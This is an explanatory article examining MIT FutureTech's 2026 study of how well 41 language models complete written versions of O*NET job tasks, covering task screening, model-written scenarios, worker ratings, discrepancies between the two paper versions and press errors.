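# How MIT FutureTech tested 41 language models on O*NET job tasks with worker ratings

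## What the study measured, and what its two versions report

In April 2026, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a large test of whether AI can do the written parts of ordinary jobs. The researchers turned descriptions of work from a US government database into short written assignments. They gave these to 41 large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write a reply to whatever a user types (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models). People with experience of the job in question then scored the replies. The researchers did not tell them that AI had written the replies.

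A revision released in July 2026 has three and a half times as many scores as the first version. Both sets of figures are still in circulation, and news reports had already muddled the first set before the revision appeared.

All nine authors work at MIT FutureTech. Neil Thompson, its director and one of the nine, described the group in an interview with Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs*, as more than 100 people, about half of them computer scientists and half economists. Matthias Mertens is the lead author. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, funded the study along with "a technology company" that the authors do not name in either version. The omission matters a little, because the researchers were grading technology companies' products and readers cannot check whether the funder's models were among them. The raters did not see model names, which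 leaves little room for favouritism in their scores.

### Occupations, tasks and job families

The database is O*NET, the Occupational Information Network. The US Department of Labor sponsors it through a grant to the North Carolina Department of Commerce, and anyone can download it for free. O*NET currently lists 1,016 occupational titles and publishes detailed data on 923 of them. Each of those 923 occupations has a list of task statements, which are single lines describing something people in the job do. The tasks can be very small or very large. The April paper's example of a five-minute task is "Prepare checks that itemize and total meal costs and sales taxes", and its example of a week-long task is "Devise programs to develop executive potential among employees in lower-level positions".

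Mertens and colleagues used release 29.2 of the database. They count 18,786 task statements, while O*NET's *Task Statements* lists 18,796 for the same release, a negligible difference. Release 31.0 has 18,838, so the list has barely grown since. For each task, the file also records the number of jobholders who responded, the date and the source of the information, but not hours worked or the number of people employed. A share of O*NET tasks is therefore not a share of working time or of jobs.

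O*NET groups occupations into job families by the work people do in them and by the skills, education and training they need. O*NET OnLine's *Browse by Job Family* lists 23 families, and Mertens and colleagues report on 22, all but the military. A family is not an industry, and some of the placements are unexpected. For example, O*NET OnLine puts accountants under Business and Financial Operations but actuaries under Computer and Mathematical. The study covers only the part of each family's work that a model can do in text, so the success rate for Installation, Maintenance, and Repair applies to the writing and problem-solving in those jobs, not to physical repairs.

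### Exposure, capability and adoption

Exposure, capability and adoption are easy to confuse in research on AI and jobs, and the restaurant checks illustrate how they differ. Someone estimates exposure by reading that task in O*NET and judging whether a language model could save a waiter time on it, without looking at any AI output. To measure capability, a researcher gives a model the orders, tax rates and discounts, and has a person who knows the job review the checks it produces. Adoption means that a restaurant actually hands the work over, which depends on what the system costs, whether the orders reach it in a usable form, and presumably who answers for a wrong bill.

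Mertens and colleagues measured the models' capability. To decide which tasks were worth testing, they used something close to an exposure estimate, made by the language model GPT-4. They say explicitly that their results do not describe adoption. Every assignment in the test came with all the information needed to complete it, whereas in a real firm that information may be scattered, expensive to connect or off limits under regulation. They also did not count the cost of putting a model to work.

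Earlier work by the same group on computer vision shows most clearly how far adoption can lag behind capability. In *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, Thompson (2026) and his colleague Damian Saccocio write that the study covered about 1,000 visual tasks in roughly 800 US occupations, and that automation made economic sense for only 23% of the wages employers paid for those tasks. The obstacle was fixed cost. A camera system that spots spoiled ingredients may pay for itself in a factory that bakes 70 million loaves a year, but it will not in a corner bakery. Language models are much cheaper to start using, so the 23% figure does not apply to them. But a firm still has to find out where it can trust the output and pay people to review it, and a worker's score for a single answer includes neither expense.

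Adoption alone does not determine what happens to jobs, because most occupations combine many tasks. Automating one task can lower the pay of the workers who remain if it was among the more expert parts of the work, or raise their pay if it was not. Thompson's examples are taxi drivers, whose wages fell once satellite navigation replaced their knowledge of the streets, and proofreaders, whose wages rose once software took over the routine checking.

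### Waves and tides

The title contrasts two ways AI could progress, based on how models' success rates change with the time a task takes a person. In a crashing wave, success drops steeply with task length, so models nearly always manage tasks below a certain length and nearly always fail above it. Each better model raises that threshold, so it affects a narrow band of work at a time, and the people doing that work get little warning. In a rising tide, models do only somewhat worse on long tasks than on short ones, and each improvement raises success by a similar amount at every length.

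The authors treat these as two ends of a continuum and place their results close to the tide end. For each tenfold increase in task duration, the success rate fell by about 7.6 percentage points in the April version and about 6.6 in the July version. The authors contrast this with the much steeper curve that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found on research and software tasks. A flat curve doesn't show how fast AI is improving, and the authors point out that a tide can rise quickly enough to cause plenty of disruption.

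### The two versions side by side

A task instance is a written scenario of about 150 words that gives one concrete case of an O*NET task. An evaluation is one worker's score, from 1 to 9, for one model's answer to one task instance. In each rating session, a worker scored five answers to the same task instance, producing five evaluations. The success rate is the share of answers that scored 7 or more, meaning they were usable without edits.

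| | April version | July version |
|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2026, posted 1 April | 21 July 2026 |
| O*NET tasks covered | over 3,000 | 6,648 |
| Task instances | no exact count (3,441 rating sessions) | 12,078 |
| Evaluations | 17,205 | 60,845 |
| Success rate, all 41 models | 60% | 60% |
| Projected success rate | 80–95% by 2029 | 88–97% by 2030 |

The success rate stayed at 60% while the data more than tripled. This is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than a replication because both versions test the same 41 models. The July data also go back to the start of collection in September 2025, so they presumably include most or all of the April scores.

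The extra data help most with the smaller job families. In April, Installation, Maintenance, and Repair had the highest success rate of any family, 73%, based on 120 evaluations from 24 rating sessions. In July, with 920 evaluations, the rate was 69.0%. Legal had the lowest rate in both versions, at 46.8% on 250 evaluations in April and 49.8% on 600 in July.

Two other changes between the April and July versions mostly don't reflect changes in AI. The projections end in different years, so the July range is not simply an upward revision of the April one. Both assume that progress continues at its recent pace, which the researchers regard as an upper bound. The abstracts also use different examples. In the April abstract, models succeed about 50% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 on tasks that take a person three to four hours, rising to about 65% by the third quarter of 2025. In the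 July abstract, they start at roughly 60% and pass 70% over the same period, but on tasks that take about an hour and a half. The figures differ because the researchers had more scores and chose a shorter task as the example, not because the models improved between April and July.

The July version also has some inconsistent counts. Mertens and colleagues write that they collected one task instance for 1,313 tasks and two for 5,335, which makes 11,983 instances, not 12,078. Dividing the 60,845 evaluations by five gives 12,169 rating sessions. If a second worker sometimes rated the same instance, that would account for part of the gap. They also give the pool of eligible tasks as 11,536 in some places and 11,538 in others. These discrepancies are all under 2% and don't visibly affect the results.

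### What the counts in the press refer to

Accounts of the April version contained much larger errors, and the paper itself contributed to some of them. The researchers drew from a pool of 11,536 O*NET tasks. They planned to have workers rate two instances of each task, with five answers per instance, for a total of 115,360 evaluations. They had collected 17,205 by April, about 15% of the total, and about 53% by July.

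The April version describes its coverage in several ways. The abstract gives "over 3,000" tasks. In the introduction, the authors describe the wider, ongoing effort, with more than 10,000 tasks and more than 20,000 instances. The results section begins with survey data on more than 11,000 tasks, and in the methods the authors write that they "collected evaluations for two task instances" for each of the 11,536. That would require at least 23,072 evaluations, but they had 17,205, so the statement describes the plan as though it were complete. In July the authors reworded it as a target.

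Fortune reported in April that the researchers had analysed performance on more than 11,000 tasks, which is the size of the pool. A journalist who took the number from the results section would have made this mistake in good faith. In MIT's own coverage, *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow’s Workforce?*, Krass first gives more than 3,000 tasks and a few paragraphs later over 11,000, as if there had been two rounds of research. Krass also writes that 40 models completed each assignment. Workers saw responses from five, but readers could get the impression that they compared all 40.

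Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* reported the counts better, with 11,500 tasks "identified" and more than 17,000 outputs evaluated, but did not mention that most of those tasks still had no scores. *MIT studied 3,000 work tasks*, in the newsletter Ninzaverse, wrongly reported the more than 17,000 evaluations as the number of workers. Each rating session involved one worker, so there were at most 3,441 workers, and fewer if anyone took part more than once.

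Articles about the study also omitted or misstated details behind its percentages. Axios reported that models could complete roughly 50% of text-based tasks in 2024 and 65% in 2025, without mentioning that these figures apply to tasks of three to four hours. Fortune treated task duration as the time the AI had to work, but it is the time a person would need. In August, Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, an article from MIT's business school, used the July counts but still put Installation, Maintenance, and Repair at more than 70%, which was true only of the April data.

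The success rate is a share of answers, not a share of tasks that AI can now do. Thompson notes that a rate of about two-thirds, his figure for the most capable models, could mean that AI handles some tasks well every time and others badly, or that it succeeds at any given task only some of the time. An employer would treat those two situations very differently. The July version blurs this distinction when it says that models "could complete 60% of tasks". Mertens was more exact with Murray, warning that the success rates do not imply that "a corresponding share of tasks can or should be automated today".

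### Later versions and data

The July version appears to be the latest. Lorica's page for the October interview links to the paper of 21 July, and Thompson was still citing more than 6,000 tasks and over 60,000 evaluations on 20 November. More may follow, since Mertens and colleagues call the July data their first collection wave and nearly half of the planned evaluations have yet to be collected. They offer the July paper on MIT FutureTech's website under its old title, which still includes the word "Preliminary", but without a data set. Outsiders need the individual scores to resolve the small discrepancies in the counts or refit the curves.

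The paper's address on the preprint server arXiv now opens the July version. Anyone who looks up the source of an April news story will find different numbers there and will need to open the first version to check the journalist's figures.

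## Selecting tasks from the O*NET database

Many O*NET tasks are physical and cannot be done by producing text. Mertens and colleagues therefore began by discarding the tasks on which a language model would save a worker little or no time. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label all 18,786 task statements, kept the 11,768 (62.6%) that passed, and excluded the other 7,018 from testing.

### What the researchers asked GPT-4

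For each statement, GPT-4 received the name of the occupation and the task, and had to estimate how much time a text-only model would save. It explained its reasoning and then chose one of five bands. The prompt illustrates each band with examples:

| Time saved | Examples in the prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | surgery, hands-on equipment repair | dropped |
| over 10%, up to 25% | a scientific experiment, with help documenting the protocol | kept |
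| over 25%, up to 50% | first draft of a report that an expert must finish | kept |
| over 50%, up to 75% | standard documentation, code for common functions | kept |
| over 75% | drafting emails, summarising documents | kept |

The saving counted only if the quality was equal, meaning that an expert in the field could not tell from the result whether the worker had used AI. It also had to be measured as a share of the whole task, from planning to final delivery.

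GPT-4 was told to imagine a worker of average expertise with a laptop and the most powerful language model available. That model could handle 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, about the length of a novel, and had no information from the past year unless the worker supplied it. GPT-4 was also told to consider technology that might reasonably reach the market within 12 to 24 months. These instructions conflict slightly, since they fix the model's specifications but also ask for a forecast.

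The prompt mentions Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the researchers list under the first quarter of 2025. The forecast therefore extended to at least early 2026, while the newest model they tested came out in August 2025. GPT-4 could have approved tasks based on systems better than any in the test, which would tend to lower the measured success rate.

It is not entirely clear which model did the labelling. Mertens and colleagues describe GPT-4 as OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, but the same prompt mentions GPT-4o, a later model. They may be using "GPT-4" loosely for a newer model in the same family.

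GPT-4 gave each task three labels, one for a text-only model, one for a text model connected to other software and databases, and one for a model that also handles images, audio and video. The researchers used only the text-only label. This suits a test in which models could reply only in writing, but it excludes tasks where a model can help only if it can open a customer's record or look at a photograph. GPT-4's replies would show how many of the 7,018 dropped tasks fit that description, but neither version of the paper gives the number.

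### Where to draw the line

A 10% threshold is low. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) explains that Eloundou and colleagues, whose exposure study the screen resembles, required a saving of at least 50%. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) set their threshold at 25% and concede that the choice is "necessarily arbitrary". Mertens and colleagues chose 10% to include work that is only partly text. Such tasks appear to make up the vast majority of those they kept, which readers would probably not guess from the abstract's phrase "text-based tasks".

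There is a good case for the low threshold, because a 50% threshold would have left mostly drafting, summarising and coding tasks. The study would then have provided much less information about nurses or mechanics, who also write as part of their work.

The drawback is that a task can pass because of only a small part of it. Suppose an experiment takes a scientist ten hours, two of them spent on documentation. A model that did all the documentation would save 20% of the time, so the experiment would pass, and the documentation would then represent the whole experiment in the data. The task "Assist students who need extra help with their coursework outside of class" did pass. In the example the researchers published, the models had to outline a 30-minute tutoring session but did not have to tutor anyone. A later check is meant to catch scenarios that cover too little of the task.

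In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) have each model split an O*NET task into two to five subtasks and label the task by the part that takes up most of the time, so that a minor component cannot decide the label. But their threshold is 50%. With a 10% threshold, the same rule would defeat the purpose of setting the threshold low, which is to include tasks with minor written components.

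A better remedy would be to publish the results by band. Mertens and colleagues don't report how many tasks fell into each band above 10%, or whether models did better on tasks where GPT-4 estimated large savings. The threshold would hardly matter if success rates were similar across bands, but if they rose from band to band, the 60% success rate would depend partly on where the researchers set the threshold.

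### Letting a model choose the tasks

Using GPT-4 to label the tasks lets the researchers apply one set of definitions to all of them. Finding people who know more than 900 occupations well enough to do this would be a large study in itself. The researchers did not use GPT-4 for scoring, and they print the full prompt so anyone can rerun it on another model.

Still, GPT-4's guesses about which tasks models can do determined which tasks were tested, and GPT-4 was one of the 41 models tested. If it is best at spotting tasks that systems like itself handle well, the pool would contain too many of those tasks and the success rate would be too high. The screen may also have dropped tasks that models do well, but those mistakes are harder to find because nobody rated any answers to the dropped tasks. Testing a few hundred of them would have shown whether this was happening.

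Neither version of the paper reports a human check of the labels. Eloundou and colleagues did run such a check, and Henseke and colleagues give the result as 66% agreement between model and human labels across 2,087 work activities, which isn't high.

Henseke and colleagues then showed how much the choice of model matters by giving nine models the same instructions and the same 1,100 combinations of task and occupation. They used each model's ratings to compute an exposure score between 0 and 1 for British jobs. The share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% with one model to 38% with another. The models agreed much more closely on the ranking, with pairwise rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92.

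A pass mark depends on the level of the ratings, not just their order, so the 62.6% figure is probably sensitive to the model that produced it, though the British spread somewhat exaggerates this risk if many jobs score close to 0.5. The choice of model probably has less effect on which job families have more eligible tasks. Henseke and colleagues also found that successive versions from one company differed as much as models from different companies, so it would help to know exactly which version of GPT-4 did the screening. Repeating the screen with GPT-4 would not reveal the problem, because running the same model again changed the ranking very little.

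*Global Automation Atlas* (2026) has its own task-level measure, which correlates at only 0.54 with the GPT-4 scores of Eloundou and colleagues across 18,739 tasks. This figure understates the agreement because the Atlas also covers forms of automation other than language models. For the part of the measure that resembles what language models do, the correlation across occupations is 0.78.

### What the 60% is a share of

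The success rate is based on answers to the 6,648 tasks that passed the screen and that workers had rated by July. These tasks make up 35% of the O*NET list.

If models did as well on the unrated tasks in the pool of 11,536 as on the rated ones, and failed every task outside the pool, their success rate for the whole list would be 60% × 11,536 / 18,786, or about 37%.

Either assumption could be wrong. In the April version, Mertens and colleagues warn that their data probably over-represent occupations that are easy to survey, and that other occupations may be harder to automate. Models may also be able to do some of the dropped tasks. The 37% figure still counts tasks in full when the model did only the written part. It is useful mainly for showing how much the headline rate can change with the denominator.

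The effect is much larger within job families. The April version gives the share of each family's tasks that passed, and the screen was the same in July. The last column of this table repeats the calculation for eight families, again treating every dropped task as a failure:

| Job family | Tasks that passed | Success rate (July) | Success rate if dropped tasks count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
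| Computer and Mathematical | 94% | 55.6% | 52% |
| Office and Administrative Support | 81% | 63.9% | 52% |
| Management | 91% | 56.0% | 51% |
| Legal | 85% | 49.8% | 42% |
| Healthcare Practitioners and Technical | 62% | 64.9% | 40% |
| Food Preparation and Serving Related | 37% | 64.8% | 24% |
| Installation, Maintenance, and Repair | 29% | 69.0% | 20% |
| Construction and Extraction | 18% | 68.4% | 12% |

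Counting the discarded tasks moves Installation, Maintenance, and Repair from first among the 22 families to nearly last, and Legal from last to the middle.

The pattern extends beyond the eight families shown. Success rates are at least 64.8% in all 11 families where the smallest shares of tasks passed (18% to 62%), and at most 63.9% in the other 11, where 71% to 94% passed. The most likely reason seems to be the selection of tasks. The builders' tasks that passed are presumably paperwork, while nearly all of a programmer's or manager's tasks passed, including the hard ones. But different workers rated each family, and some groups may be more lenient. Either way, the July success rates do not show that AI is closer to replacing mechanics than lawyers.

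### Weighting by importance, hours or employment

Neither version describes any weighting. The success rate is a simple share of evaluations, so a task that workers do every hour counts no more than one they do once a year. Tasks count unequally only by accident, because a task with two rated scenarios generally counts twice as much as a task with one.

A weighted success rate would be Σ(w × s) / Σw, where s is the success rate on a task, w is the task's weight, and Σ means the sum over all tasks. The effect of weighting would depend on the weights used.

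Weighting tasks by importance would probably change the results very little. O*NET has ratings from 1 to 5 for how important each task is to an occupation. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) used them as weights when averaging a different AI score across each occupation's tasks, and the weighted averages correlated at 0.9995 with the unweighted ones. Ratings on such a short scale don't differ enough to shift an average much.

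Mouchel and colleagues weight each task by its estimated share of working time, because a simple average could differ greatly from one weighted by hours. In an occupation with four tasks, for example, a model might succeed 80% of the time on three that together fill a tenth of the week, and 20% of the time on a fourth that fills the rest. Its simple average would be 65%, but its weighted average would be 26%. The researchers estimate each task's share from what jobholders told O*NET about how relevant the task is and how often they do it.

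Mertens and colleagues may already have the data for such a calculation, since they asked each rater how long the task takes and how often it comes up. Weighting by duration alone would lower the overall success rate by perhaps five percentage points, because success on a 25-hour task is about 54% on the July curve and roughly a tenth of the evaluations concern tasks at least that long. Weighting by frequency as well might offset some of that drop, because people presumably do week-long tasks less often than five-minute ones.

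Weighting by employment would make occupations with more workers count for more. Among the tasks that passed, this can't change the average much, because every job family's success rate is between 49.8% and 69.0%. Weighting all 22 families equally gives an average of 62%. Counting the dropped tasks as failures widens the range to between 12% and 52%, so the employment-weighted average then depends heavily on how many people work in construction and how many in offices.

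Even a rate weighted by employment would not be a share of jobs, since O*NET lists about 20 tasks per occupation.

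## Turning task descriptions into test cases

An O*NET task statement is too general to serve as an assignment. *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025) notes that people wrote the statements by hand from interviews with workers. Each statement has to fit everyone in the occupation, so the one about devising programmes to develop executive potential among junior employees leaves out the company's size, the budget and what the finished programme should contain. A model given only this statement would have to invent those details or answer in generalities. If five models invented five different companies, a worker could not compare their answers or say how long the job would take a person.

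Mertens and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5, one of the newest of the 41 models they tested, to write six detailed instances of each O*NET task. GPT-5 then checked its own work with three filters. Workers later rejected any instance they found unrealistic.

### How GPT-5 wrote the scenarios

In the prompt, the researchers gave GPT-5 an occupation and a task statement, told it to imagine holding that job, and asked for a scenario. The main rules were:

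- one coherent situation, not several unrelated subtasks
- at most 150 words, and fewer for simple jobs
- difficult enough for an experienced worker, but without demanding more education than the occupation usually requires
- plain language for manual and vocational jobs, with technical details only where the task needs them
- a situation from regular work, without the style of an exam
- answerable in three pages or less

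The length limit saves the raters effort. The difficulty rule affects the results more, because easier scenarios would produce a higher success rate, and their difficulty depends on GPT-5's estimate of what an experienced worker can do.

The rules also conflict a little. The researchers wanted no exam questions, but they also told GPT-5 that the scenario should test "the respondent's advanced knowledge and practical expertise". Some of the published scenarios read like tests. The restaurant bill, for example, combines a happy-hour discount, a free dish, a gift card and two tax rates. A waiter has probably dealt with each of these, but seldom with all of them on one bill.

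Another rule required scenarios to keep a "professional, positive nature", presumably to prevent offensive content. The rule may also have excluded unpleasant parts of some jobs, such as dismissing an employee, but there are too few published scenarios to tell.

### The three filters

GPT-5 then read each scenario again under three separate prompts:

| Filter | What GPT-5 had to decide | Example in the prompt |
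|---|---|---|
| Text output | Can a model do this by writing text alone? | Describing a sunset passes; sending an email fails |
| Missing information | Does the scenario refer to essential information that it doesn't include? | None |
| Coverage | How much of the O*NET task does the scenario represent? | A draft user manual covers 90–100% of a technical writer's task |

When a scenario failed, GPT-5 wrote a new one, for up to ten rounds per task. The researchers dropped 232 tasks for which it had not produced enough valid scenarios. That left 11,536 tasks with six instances each, or 69,216 in total. Most of these are spares, since the researchers plan to collect ratings for only two instances per task.

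For the coverage filter, GPT-5 chose one of six ranges, from 0–10% to 90–100%. Neither version of the paper gives the cut-off. Mertens and colleagues write only that an instance had to represent "a meaningful portion" of the task. This omission is serious because a 10% cut-off would let a scenario leave out nine-tenths of the work and still count as a test of the task, whereas a 75% cut-off would require it to include most of the work.

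The cut-off was probably low. The GPT-4 screen had let in tasks with only a small written part, and a scenario can hardly cover most of the work in such a task. If the researchers had required scenarios to cover even half the work, they would presumably have lost far more than the 232 of 11,768 tasks (2%) that they did.

Repeated attempts may also be part of the explanation. If a poor scenario had a one-in-five chance of passing because GPT-5 misjudged it, the chance of at least one such scenario passing in ten independent attempts would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Neither version reports how many scenarios failed at the first attempt or which filter each one failed, which would show how much this matters.

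Using a different model for the filtering would also have been safer. If GPT-5 misses a gap while writing a scenario, it may well miss it again when checking.

### From doing a task to describing it

In the prompt, the researchers explained the coverage scale to GPT-5 with the example of a home health aide. The O*NET task is to help clients with bathing, eating and dressing, and the proposed scenario is "Write a procedure for assisting clients with eating." The prompt gives the correct coverage as 0–10%, because the aide's work is physical care and the scenario produces only a document.

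A scenario that asks a model to feed a client fails the text-output filter, and the easiest fix is to ask for a procedure, a plan or an outline instead. The new scenario passes, but it tests whether the model can describe the work. The coverage filter is supposed to catch such scenarios. The researchers told GPT-5 to "heavily discount" scenarios that involve only planning or writing when the real task is mainly action.

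Some tasks that involve more than writing got through the screening. In one published scenario, for the O*NET task "Train people in computer system use", a systems administrator has to move 25 staff to a new login system. The model has to design a 60-to-90-minute session with a demonstration, an exercise and a quiz, but it doesn't train anyone. The tutoring scenario has the same problem. These scenarios still measure something useful, because preparing a session is part of teaching. But a trainer also has to notice who is lost and find another way to explain, and a written plan can't show whether a model could do that.

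The "Emerging Leaders" scenario, which the rating worker said would take a person a week, matches its task better because the O*NET statement calls for a programme, and a programme design is a document. GPT-5 expanded that one line into a scenario about a manufacturer with 1,200 employees that loses 18% of its frontline supervisors each year. The chief operating officer wants a nine-month programme for 20 to 30 promising employees across three shifts and two sites. The budget is $150,000, the programme can take up no more than 10% of participants' working time, and the workforce has a union. The answer must include selection criteria, a curriculum, a role for managers, measures of success and a plan for the risks.

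Even here, GPT-5 did some of the specialist's work when it wrote the scenario, which already specified coaching, feedback from colleagues, three temporary assignments and a final project for each participant. In a real company, the specialist might first have to find out why supervisors are leaving, and would probably need to consult the union and persuade managers to release people from their shifts. The worker's estimate of a week may include some of this. The models had to answer in no more than 700 words, so a good answer is closer to a first proposal than to a week's finished work.

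A success can mean that the whole job task is finished or only part of it. A waiter can hand a correct restaurant bill to a customer, but someone still has to deliver the training that a usable training plan describes.

### What the workers checked

Before scoring anything, each worker picked a task from a list for their occupation and read one of its instances. The worker had to confirm that they understood the instance and that it was realistic and representative of the task. Otherwise, they received another one. The researchers removed any instance that a worker called unrealistic or unrepresentative, so later participants never saw it. They did not ask about representativeness in a pilot group that makes up 1.6% of the July data.

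This step is more accurately described as the main validation of the model's filtering, because it was the only one in which people who know the job judged the scenarios. Mertens and colleagues called it a "secondary validation" in April.

Neither version reports how often workers rejected an instance, but no task had all six of its instances rejected. If workers had rejected 30% of instances at random, about five of the 6,648 tasks in the July data would have lost all six (0.3⁶ × 6,648). The rejection rate was therefore probably below 30%, and lower still if rejections clustered on the same tasks.

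A low rejection rate could mean that GPT-5 wrote convincing scenarios, or that workers were lenient because anyone who rejected an instance had to read another before continuing the paid survey. A single worker's approval was also enough to accept an instance, although two people in the same occupation may do quite different work.

A realistic scenario can still be too easy. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to recreate parts of two human-written reading tests, one about negation and the other about quantities. Language-processing researchers who compared the model's edits to the test material with edits by people generally preferred the model's, which followed the guidelines more closely. But when a range of models took both versions, the human-written edits were harder, and the models ranked differently on them.

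This result shows that reviewers can approve of model-written material without noticing a drop in difficulty. It does not show that the MIT scenarios were too easy, because reading tests differ greatly from job tasks and GPT-4 Turbo is older than GPT-5. Workers in the MIT study reported how difficult each task was, but neither version includes their answers. It would have been more direct to ask them whether the scenario was easier or harder than the same task usually is at work.

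### What a self-contained scenario leaves out

Each scenario had to include everything a model needed to answer in a single reply. This rules out tasks, or parts of tasks, that require a worker to find information, open and edit files, use software, or go back and forth with a client or colleague. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their design excludes some aspects of work, and they rely on the workers' realism check to limit the problem.

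In their four-hour example, a project manager has to prepare a 10-to-12-slide status presentation for a customer. The scenario includes the figures: 62% of the work is complete against a planned 68%, the project will finish three weeks late, and costs are 5% over budget. The test case therefore leaves out collecting and checking those numbers, which could take a good part of the four hours in a real job.

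In the same scenario, the model must explain why the project-tracking software shows 65% of the work complete while the finance department shows 58%. The text doesn't give the reason. A project manager would call finance, but a model can only suggest possible explanations. GPT-5 still approved the scenario, probably because the missing-information filter is narrow. It rejects a scenario only if the text explicitly refers to absent information and a model could not write a coherent answer without it. Here, a model could write a coherent answer by making a plausible guess.

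The filter may also have passed scenarios that depended on facts a model answering from memory did not have. The researchers told GPT-5 not to count information as missing if a model could find it online, but neither version mentions giving the 41 models web search.

After scoring the five answers, workers said whether they had enough information and context to evaluate them, and the researchers discarded the data from anyone who did not agree that they had enough. This protects the quality of the scores, but it is a weaker check on the scenario, because a person can often judge a presentation without having everything they would need to prepare it.

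The success rate is probably higher than it would be in a workplace because the test cases are self-contained. But a model with access to files and software might do better on some tasks than one limited to a single written reply. The 60% success rate is best understood as applying to the writing stage of a task, after somebody has gathered the material.

### Whether GPT-5 benefited from writing the test

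GPT-5 answered scenarios that it had also written and filtered. Neither version of the paper tests whether this gave it an advantage. Two studies from 2025 suggest that any advantage was small, though probably not zero.

In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests in mathematics and language understanding. They compared each model's score on its own test with its score on a test written by people, measuring both relative to the average of all seven models. On average, the models' relative scores were higher on their own tests by 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding, or about 10% and 6% of the average score.

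Most of this advantage came from wrong answer keys. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to make the same mistake when taking the test, and is then marked correct. Yuan and colleagues attribute 67% of the advantage in mathematics and 80% in language understanding to these errors. The MIT study has no answer keys, because workers judged the answers.

The other sources of advantage do apply to it. A model may choose questions in areas where it is strong, or phrase them in a way that is easy for it to understand. Together these gave an advantage of 0.045 in mathematics and 0.014 in language understanding. If the same proportions held for job tasks, a model with a true success rate of 60% would gain between one and three percentage points. This estimate is rough, partly because Yuan and colleagues used another model instead of human annotators when measuring the effect of question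 choice.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, found even less of an effect in English. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts for translation, and used a separate program to grade the translations. In languages that the models write poorly, such as Bemba and Aymara, each model ranked up to a quarter of a place higher among the three on its own texts. In English, Claude gained 0.08 of a place and the other two gained nothing. The likely reason is that the models write varied English, but in those languages they repeat patterns that suit their own translations.

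In a further experiment, Xu and colleagues had each model both write chatbot questions and judge the answers. They describe the bias in English as near zero, which is true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 favoured itself by 0.205 of a place, almost as much as in Bemba (0.218). The judging may account for all of this, and the MIT study used human judges. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that OpenAI's models are free of the problem.

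The overall success rate would barely change in any case. Four of the 41 models are versions of GPT-5. If all four gained three points and each model supplied an equal share of the answers, the overall rate would rise by about 0.3 points. The trend over time would change slightly more. Three of the ten models the researchers count as frontier models in the final quarter are versions of GPT-5, and no version of GPT-5 appears in an earlier quarter. The same three-point gain would raise the final quarter's success rate by almost a point and make recent progress look a little faster than it was.

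The researchers could have easily reduced this risk by having models from three companies each write two of the six instances. Yuan and colleagues combined tests from several models, had the models rephrase one another's questions and correct one another's answer keys, and gave less weight to the more biased tests. The average correlation between the results and those from human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

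### Having professionals write the cases

People who do the job could write the scenarios instead, as they did for GDPval, OpenAI's test covering 44 occupations. A professional can start from a real event and include awkward details that GPT-5 might omit.

The study needed 23,072 scenarios, two for each of 11,536 tasks. If each took half an hour to write by hand, one person would need almost six years of full-time work to write them all, before anyone reviewed the results. Generating the scenarios with GPT-5 let the researchers cover nearly every occupation and replace a rejected scenario immediately.

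Paying people to write scenarios does not guarantee good ones either. Gill and colleagues point out that crowdworkers who earn more by working faster may reuse the same patterns. Model-written tests, though, need more human review than one might expect from their low price. In the same study, one prompt produced valid questions in all 16 cases first checked, but in only 88.7% of a larger sample.

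*A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) proposes having experts fill in a short template about the scope and goals of a test, from which a model then writes the cases. In the MIT study, workers could have described the last time they did a task, and GPT-5 could have turned their notes into a scenario. As a smaller step, professionals could write a few hundred scenarios for tasks already in the data, and the researchers could run the same models on them. If success rates were lower than on GPT-5's scenarios, those scenarios were probably too easy, and if GPT-5's rate fell more than the other models' rates, it had probably benefited from writing its own test.

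## Choosing 41 models and collecting their answers

Mertens and colleagues collected answers to the scenarios from 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025. Twenty-one are proprietary, meaning the developer controls who can run them. The other 20 are open-weight, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run them.

The researchers wanted models of various sizes, ages and licences, and sorted them into five groups. A model's size is its number of parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

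| Group | Proprietary | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Big (typically over 200 billion parameters) | GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen 3 235B, DeepSeek-V3 |
| Medium (typically 30–120 billion) | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Medium | Llama 4 Scout, GPT-OSS 120B, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 3 32B |
| Small (typically under 20 billion) | GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Qwen 3 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Granite 3.3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B |
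| Wild cards (reasoning models, very small models) | o3, GPT-5 with thinking, o4-mini, GPT-5 nano | DeepSeek-R1, Granite 3.3 2B, QwQ-32B, Gemma 3 1B |
| Old (largely superseded) | GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Opus 3, Claude Haiku 3, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 70B, Qwen 2 7B, Qwen 2 72B |

OpenAI made 12 of the 41 models, more than any other company. Meta made seven (Llama), Anthropic six (Claude), Alibaba six (Qwen and QwQ), and Google five (Gemini and Gemma). GPT-5 counts twice because the researchers also ran it with "thinking", a mode in which the model works through a problem at length before answering.

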